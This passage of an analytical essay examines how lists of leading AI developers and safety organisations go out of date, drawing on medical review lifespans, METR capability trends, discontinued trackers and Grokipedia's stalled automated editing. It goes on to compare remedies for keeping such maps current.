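Compared with the 13 developers, the 2023 list has 20 errors. It includes 13 groups that do not match and omits seven companies. Takeovers, closures and new companies explain very few of these errors, though they are the changes most likely to make the news. Adept and Inflection lost their teams, and Thinking Machines is new. Aleph Alpha changed its business. The other 16 errors concern organisations that existed in 2023 and, as far as is known, carried on with broadly the same work. They either never met this standard or became more or less important.

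One new entrant is Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded in 2025. A search in 2023 could not have found it, but a map made then that recorded key people as well as organisations would at least have included her.

Closures are easier to find among the public bodies on Maas's map than among its developers. The map includes the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which published its final report in September 2024 and then stopped work. It also lists the Council of Europe's Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, although that committee's mandate had ended in 2021 and a new committee had already replaced it. An entry like that is wrong from the day the map is published, and it can stay wrong for years because a body that has finished its work seldom makes news.

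After a merger, the work usually continues under a different owner. xAI took over the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. Maas's entry for xAI still leads to a working developer, so it counts as correct in the test. But anyone who wants to influence xAI's budget or safety policy now has to consider SpaceX's management and investors, who were not on the map.

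Some deals have much the same effect as a takeover without a change of owner. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and paid for a licence to its models, in a deal that press reports valued at about $650 million. Inflection kept its name, its legal existence and a business selling AI to companies, so checking a map against company registers would have revealed no error. Britain's competition regulator looked at where the staff and technology had gone, and decided in September 2024 that the deal counted as a merger under its rules, but allowed it.

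Release policies can change while ownership and staff stay the same. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. In June 2025 the company published the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models. A map that described Baidu as a closed developer would have become wrong immediately, though the company still belonged on it.

Shifts in importance are the hardest to see, because nothing about the organisation has to change. In August 2022 Verfassungsblog called Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters built by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the biggest public AI model. The academy still exists, but it has no model in Epoch AI's 2026 data. DeepSeek rose from a new company that few people outside China had heard of to one of the best-known developers in the world. Both changes came mainly from what competitors did or failed to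 do, so a mapmaker who checked only the organisations already on the list could miss them.

### How long medical reviews last

Medicine has better evidence than AI policy on how long a published summary stays accurate. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005, each about a particular drug, device or procedure. A review counted as needing an update if new trials changed whether a main result was statistically significant, if they changed the size of an effect by at least half, or if there was important new information about harms or effectiveness.

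The median review lasted 5.5 years before one of these signals appeared, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.6 to 7.6 years. Within two years of publication, 23 per cent had a signal, including 7 per cent that already had one when they were published. The two-year figure falls to 11 per cent if the two years are counted from the end of the search instead.

These figures are close to what a constant risk would produce. If half of all reviews go out of date within 5.5 years, a constant risk means that the share out of date within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/5.5). That gives 22 per cent after two years, close to the 23 per cent that Shojania and colleagues observed, and 31 per cent after three years, roughly the age of Maas's review.

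Reviews go out of date faster in some subjects than in others. Reviews of heart and circulatory medicine had 2.7 times the risk of needing an update at any given time. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate that reviews in fields that publish a great deal have a median life of just under three years. When its researchers updated a review of pain studies in animals after three years, they had 11,000 new publications to check.

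Three years is not a safe estimate of how long a map lasts in a busy field like AI, because a map can go out of date one name at a time, unlike a review, which goes out of date when its answer changes. If each of 19 names had a median life of 5.5 years and they went out of date independently at a constant rate, the median time until the first did so would be 5.5/19 years, or about three and a half months. At the same rate of decay, a document could therefore last for years or only months, depending on whether one wrong entry is enough to make it unusable.

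New evidence also changes a medical review more gradually than a ranking of AI developers. The reviews in the sample had a median of 13 studies and 2,663 participants, so one new trial is usually added to many older results and may not change the answer. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* found that only eight of 204 updated reviews with a combined analysis of the main outcome changed their conclusion. In a ranking of AI developers, a single release can put a company near the top, and its weaker models from the year before do not lower its position.

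The question in a medical review also usually stays the same. A review of whether a drug prevents strokes will still be about that drug and strokes five years later. A map of leading AI developers, however, depends on what "leading" means, which can change while the map is in use. The medical figures show that careful work can be out of date at publication, but they don't establish how long a list of organisations will stay current.

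### Why AI progress is a poor clock

Measured AI progress is much faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, the same measure behind Mozilla's comparison of open and closed models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) calls this the model's time horizon. METR (2026) found that time horizons doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, later estimated that they are doubling about every 3.6 months, a figure that comes largely from software tasks.

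How fast AI time horizons are growing seems to be better established than how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

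Equal multiples of task length do not always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that real work is messier than METR's tests. Naam calculates that at 80 per cent reliability, estimates based on METR's method are 33 times OpenAI's own internal figure and 41 times Google's.

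That dispute matters a great deal for predicting what AI will do at work, but much less for judging the age of a map. Six of the 19 names on Maas's list were still among the 13 developers a year and a half after early 2025. If the names had halved every 3.6 months, fewer than one would have been left by early 2025, after about 15 months.

The doubling time does not show how quickly a list of leaders goes out of date, because it measures how fast the best models improve, while the list depends on how developers compare with one another. Suppose one developer's best model has a time horizon of 24 hours and a rival's has one of eight hours. If both time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will reach about 240 and 80 hours after a year, and the developers will still be in the same order.

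A rival overtakes the leader only if it improves faster. If the leader's horizon is *k* times as long as the rival's and doubles every *a* months, while the rival's doubles every *b* months, the rival needs log₂ *k* / (1/*b* − 1/*a*) months to catch up. With *k* = 3, *a* = 3.6 and *b* = 3, that is about 28.5 months. The whole field can therefore progress rapidly while the group of leaders stays fairly stable, which is roughly what happened at the top of Maas's list.

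When progress is faster, a delay leaves a developer further behind. The leader's time horizon is about 1.8 times as long as that of a developer six months behind if horizons double every seven months, but 3.2 times as long if they double every 3.6 months. A company that loses its research team, as Inflection did, can therefore fall too far behind to compete sooner than it would have a few years ago.

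The doubling time is a better guide to how long a capability threshold will last. Suppose a map includes any developer whose model can complete eight-hour tasks half the time. A developer whose model can now complete one-hour tasks at that rate needs three doublings to qualify. That would take 21 months at the older pace and just under 11 at the newer one. The list would then fill up as one based on a fixed compute threshold does.

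### A rough rate for organisations

A more suitable estimate has to come from lists of organisations themselves. If names drop out at a constant rate and a share *s* still qualifies after *t* years, half are gone after *t* × ln 2 / −ln *s* years, which is the list's half-life. Of the ten companies the Stanford team graded in October 2023, four were among the 13 developers with scored models in 2026, which implies a half-life of about 2.1 years. Six of the ten were still on the team's own list in December 2025, which implies about 2.9 years.

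Developers survive much longer than they stay among the leaders. After three years, 16 of Maas's 19 groups (84 per cent) still seem to be developing or researching their own AI, close to the 81 per cent for GCRI's projects. Those shares imply half-lives of ten years or more. The estimates for leading companies are rough, because they rest on ten names and partly reflect different selection rules. Even so, they suggest that developers survive several times longer than they stay among the leaders, and that a list of leaders can lose half its names in two or three years while nearly every organisation on it stays in business.

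## How maps are kept up to date and why upkeep stops

A list of leading developers can lose half its names in two or three years, so its makers have to keep checking it for as long as people use it. Since 2025 several list makers have stopped doing so, including some with staff and funding.

### Trackers that ended

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 to grade what leading developers were doing about safety. He had no funding or organisation behind him. He planned to keep the site current, but said feedback would determine whether he kept spending most of his time on it or mostly dropped it. In 2025 he redid the content from scratch, as he explained in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*.

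Stein-Perlman seems to have stopped working on the site around September 2025. His last post about AI companies' safety practices dates from late August, and by October he was writing about political donations. His forum profile now lists the site as previous work. When he launched it, he expected a better-known organisation to produce something similar soon, and the Future of Life Institute published its first AI Safety Index in December 2024. Readers therefore still have a scorecard, though its editions come out about half a year apart.

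Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory closed two of its tools on 11 May 2026, despite having a team. PARAT tracked AI research papers, patents and hiring at hundreds of companies, including the whole S&P 500. ORCA tracked activity in thousands of open-source software projects. The observatory's *Saying goodbye to ORCA and PARAT* attributes the closures to "difficult prioritization choices" in maintaining a growing set of tools. Staff would concentrate on the others, such as the AGORA database of AI laws.

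PARAT's data was last updated on 14 October 2025, and ORCA's on 23 September. Both websites then ran for about seven months without new data. The final datasets and code can still be downloaded, so another group could start from them.

Money for upkeep does not necessarily cover research. QURI, a nonprofit that makes forecasting software, lost its last full-time employee when its founder left for Google DeepMind. According to *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, QURI has enough money for servers, software updates and bookkeeping for at least four years. A calculator still works if nobody does new research, but a map maintained this way would become steadily less accurate while staying online.

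### Two maps that people still maintain

The AISafety.com map covers AI safety organisations and projects. It began in 2023 as AISafety.world, paid for by a bounty from Nonlinear, a nonprofit that supports such projects. In the comments on *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, a reader asked how the map would be funded in future, and the person who replied knew of no plans. Volunteers have helped keep it going.

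Under AISafety.world's *Criteria for inclusion*, an entry on the map must have reducing existential risk from AI as a goal, have produced at least one output towards it, and still be active and likely to produce more. Exceptions are allowed for new groups whose founders have a good record. Anyone can suggest a correction. The original map drew on a public spreadsheet and took suggestions through an online form and a chat channel. In April 2025, *Map of AI Safety v2* (Robertson, 2025) announced a redesign with 16 categories, a searchable list and a "graveyard" for discontinued projects.

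The version marked as updated on 25 March 2026 still listed AI Lab Watch as an active project, about six months after upkeep of that project appears to have ended. It also included a blog that its own description called "no longer active", and two developers, xAI and DeepSeek, whose main purpose is not to reduce existential risk. Some of this may be deliberate, since an old blog can still be worth reading and newcomers need to know who the developers are. But a reader who relied on the published criteria would misjudge what an entry on the map means.

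Epoch AI has paid staff and a more regular routine. It searches for new models every week. According to its *Database updates*, it also adds entries almost every day, refreshes the download file daily and automatically updates citation counts at the start of each month. Staff often add a compute estimate later, so a new model can be in the database for some time before anyone can rank it by compute.

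Epoch AI also reviews existing entries, as its older *Epoch Database Guide* describes. Notes attached to each entry explain how staff reached their estimates, and readers can report errors by email. Epoch AI's *Changelog* has three entries, from June 2024 to July 2025, all about definitions, documentation or layout. It shows that the documentation once covered only notable models, but not when someone corrected a particular model's figure.

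The text describing the database has gone out of date faster than the data, because a program refreshes the data every day but someone has to remember to update the text. In June 2026 the documentation's overview still described "over two thousand" models, when the database held more than 3,500.

### What each remedy can fix

The easiest remedy is to date every entry, so that readers can see which ones are old. A single date for the whole map is not enough, as AI Lab Watch's place on the March 2026 version shows. Failure First's *AI Safety Map (AISafety.com)*, an entry in another directory of safety groups, has its own "last verified" date. It also has separate ratings for confidence in the data and confidence that the entry belongs in the directory. Ideally an entry would also give the date of its evidence, since someone can check a page today and copy a figure from three years ago. Dating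 entries does not help readers notice missing ones.

A mapmaker can also publish a rule for inclusion instead of a list of names, as most of the laws on frontier AI do. A rule such as "the ten developers with the largest training runs" will still make sense in 2028. But readers have to find out for themselves who qualifies, and they often can't when the rule depends on training compute. A rule is also harder to test. If a list omits Moonshot, somebody will probably complain, but people may not notice for years that a rule would exclude it.

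Reviewing a map after set events, such as a merger, a major release or a new law, directs effort to the times when the map is most likely to be wrong. How well this works depends largely on which events are chosen. Most of the errors in Maas's list of developers didn't involve a lost team, a change of business or a new company, so a mapmaker who waited for such news would have missed them. Reviewing after every significant release would catch more errors but take far more work, because releases are frequent. Epoch AI's data include 58 scored models from the first seven and a half months of 2026, nearly two a week.

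Maintainers could review a map whenever a developer that is not on it comes within, say, five points of the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K3 would have met that test in July 2026. The scores have margins of error of two or three points, so some reviews would be false alarms, but each would involve looking at only one company. This would be better than reviewing the map only when a different company takes the top score. That happens only about three times a year, but neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has ever held the top score, so their rise would not have prompted a review.

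Removing inactive entries improves precision if the mapmaker can identify them. *AI Startup Survival Tracker*, one person's project, scores 578 AI start-ups on seven public signals, such as whether the website works and whether the company is hiring. In May 2026 it rated 51 of them "likely dead" and put 389, about two-thirds, on a watchlist, which is too many to narrow the search for inactive companies much. Signals like these can also miss a company that has lost most of its staff but still exists, such as Inflection.

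Deleting an entry also destroys evidence. For example, measuring how fast safety organisations close requires a record of those that did, which the 2025 survey of the field largely lacked. A graveyard of closed projects keeps that record without cluttering the main map, but it is only useful for this purpose if it includes each project's closing date.

Old versions of a map cost almost nothing to store. Readers can use them to see what the makers believed at the time and to measure how much has changed, as they can with GCRI's two surveys. Epoch AI's downloadable file changes daily, so researchers who want others to be able to repeat their analysis should keep a dated copy. The main drawback of keeping old versions is that search engines may return one and careless readers may mistake it for the current map, but a clear notice at the top can mostly prevent this.

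Mapmakers have several ways to leave room for organisations they do not know about. AISafety.world's criteria include an exception that lets in a named group before it has produced anything, which makes it more practical than Maas's placeholder for future laboratories. A similar exception on a map of developers could have admitted Thinking Machines as soon as Mira Murati founded it. It would have been less likely to admit DeepSeek, whose founder came from a hedge fund, and it favours people the mapmakers already know.

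A mapmaker can also estimate how many names are missing by having two people search separately. If the searches are independent, and the first person finds *a* organisations, the second finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the total is roughly *a* × *b* / *m*. For lists of 40 and 30 names with 24 in common, the estimated total is 50. The two lists together contain 46 names, so about four are missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It doubles the work of searching, and it gives too low a total if both people tend to miss the same organisations, as two people searching only in English would.

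Medicine has a more complete procedure, the living systematic review. Researchers commit in advance to searching for new evidence at set intervals, often every month, and decide what kind of evidence will lead them to revise the review. They also decide when to stop these regular updates, for instance once the answer is settled. Epoch AI's weekly search and monthly citation update are the nearest equivalent among the maps described here.

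The rule for stopping may be the most useful part of the procedure for mapmakers to borrow. If the Emerging Technology Observatory had promised to mark PARAT as inactive after three months without new data, it would have warned users in January 2026. The procedure's weakness is that it needs steady work from people who may have no steady funding, and a promise of monthly searches would not have kept Stein-Perlman at AI Lab Watch.

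These remedies address different faults.

| Remedy | Names that no longer belong | Missing names | Wrong facts | Outdated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date every entry | Warns readers | No | Warns readers | No |
| Publish a rule, not names | Avoids them | Avoids them | No | No |
| Review after set events | Some | Some | Some | Only after a new law or similar |
| Remove inactive entries | Yes | No | No | No |
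| Keep old versions | No | No | Helps trace them | Helps reveal it |
| Leave room for unknown entrants | No | Some | No | No |
| Follow a living-review procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the team reviews the rule too |

The last column is the weakest, because someone can do all of this well and still apply the wrong rule. The best check on the rule is to compare the map occasionally with one based on different evidence. For example, anyone who checked a performance ranking in July 2026 would have seen that Moonshot was missing from the pledges and scorecards.

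### Automated upkeep

If people tire of maintaining maps, AI models might do it for them. Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia that xAI launched in October 2025, is a large test of this idea. The company's Grok model writes the articles and decides which changes to make. Readers can only suggest edits. By February 2026 Grok was also making most of the suggestions, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

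At first, Grokipedia typically decided on a suggested edit in about three minutes, but the decisions stopped around 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions from the following three months. To check whether Grok was still changing articles out of sight, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found no changes to the main text.

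One of the tested suggestions concerned the sort of fact a map of AI actors needs. SpaceX, which owns xAI, first sold shares to the public on 12 June. Users began proposing this addition to the SpaceX article the next day, and their suggestions were still waiting in August. Spam and difficult judgements can't explain the halt, because about 97 per cent of the suggestions were factual updates, and Grok had been approving about three-quarters of these.

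There were signs of trouble before the halt. Grok's own suggestions had stopped in stages between March and mid-April. In August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, but people had submitted only some 3,000 since April, about 216 a week. Most of the backlog therefore probably dates from before the halt, and anyone at xAI watching the queue could have seen it grow.

The record of past edits was unreliable too. After a mass rewrite on 14 March, the site relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected, apparently because it could no longer find the passages they referred to. DiResta and Robertson could show this only because other researchers had saved the original decisions. This is a good reason to keep old versions where the map's own software cannot alter them.

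Монахова reports in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* that Grok has since started checking articles again, beginning with pages such as those on Barack Obama and Elon Musk. The halt is weak evidence about whether AI models can maintain a reference work, since Grok had been handling updates quickly until then. It is better evidence that automated upkeep can stop as abruptly as human upkeep, and that readers may not notice for months because the pages look the same.

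Combining automated search with human review has worked better. Epoch AI uses a program to look for new models, its staff decide what to record, and the database has kept growing. This description of the methods is Epoch AI's own, and the search may involve little AI. The survey of safety organisations that relied on Gemini Deep Research in 2025 did less well and missed several groups that readers named almost at once. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a similar search today would probably find more, but whoever ran it would still need an independent way to find out what it had missed.

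Readers can sometimes tell when upkeep has stopped. If each name on a list of 20 leaders has a half-life of 2.5 years, the chance that all 20 still qualify after six months is 2^(−20 × 0.5/2.5), or about 6 per cent. This assumes that names drop out independently, which is only roughly true. Even so, a list of leaders that has not changed for half a year has more likely been neglected than stayed accurate.

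### A short list or a complete one

A mapmaker with limited time can revise a short list often or a complete list rarely. The two lists go out of date at different speeds. The next table shows the share of names that would still belong on each list if half the remaining leaders dropped off the short list every 2.5 years and projects on the complete list closed at the rate found in GCRI's surveys.

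| Time since last review | Short list of leaders | Complete list of active projects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 93% | 98% |
| 6 months | 87% | 97% |
| 1 year | 76% | 93% |
| 2 years | 57% | 87% |
| 3 years | 44% | 81% |

Just before each review, a short list reviewed every three months is therefore about as precise as a complete list reviewed once a year, but it takes much less time to maintain. If checking one entry takes 20 minutes, four reviews a year of 15 names take 20 hours, while one review of 400 names takes 133. The complete list also needs a search for new names, which took GCRI's team most of a summer.

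The table shows only precision, so it makes old complete lists look better than they are. After three years, most of the names on GCRI's first list still belonged there, but the list lacked more than half of the projects that should have been on it.

The short list is clearly better for a campaigner choosing a target, or for a journalist or official who needs to know which companies are ahead this month. Funders looking for neglected groups need the complete list, and an entry a year out of date does them little harm because they will contact the group before giving it money.

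Regulators have the hardest choice, because a short list could leave out a developer they are supposed to supervise, while a complete one may be a year old when an incident happens. They can combine the two by checking the leaders every few months and searching the whole field once a year, with an extra check whenever an unlisted developer comes close to the lead. They can also require companies to report changes, as New York and Illinois do, which shifts much of the work to the people who know the facts first. Volunteers have no such power and can usually keep only a short list up to date, although AI Lab Watch ended despite grading only a handful of companies.
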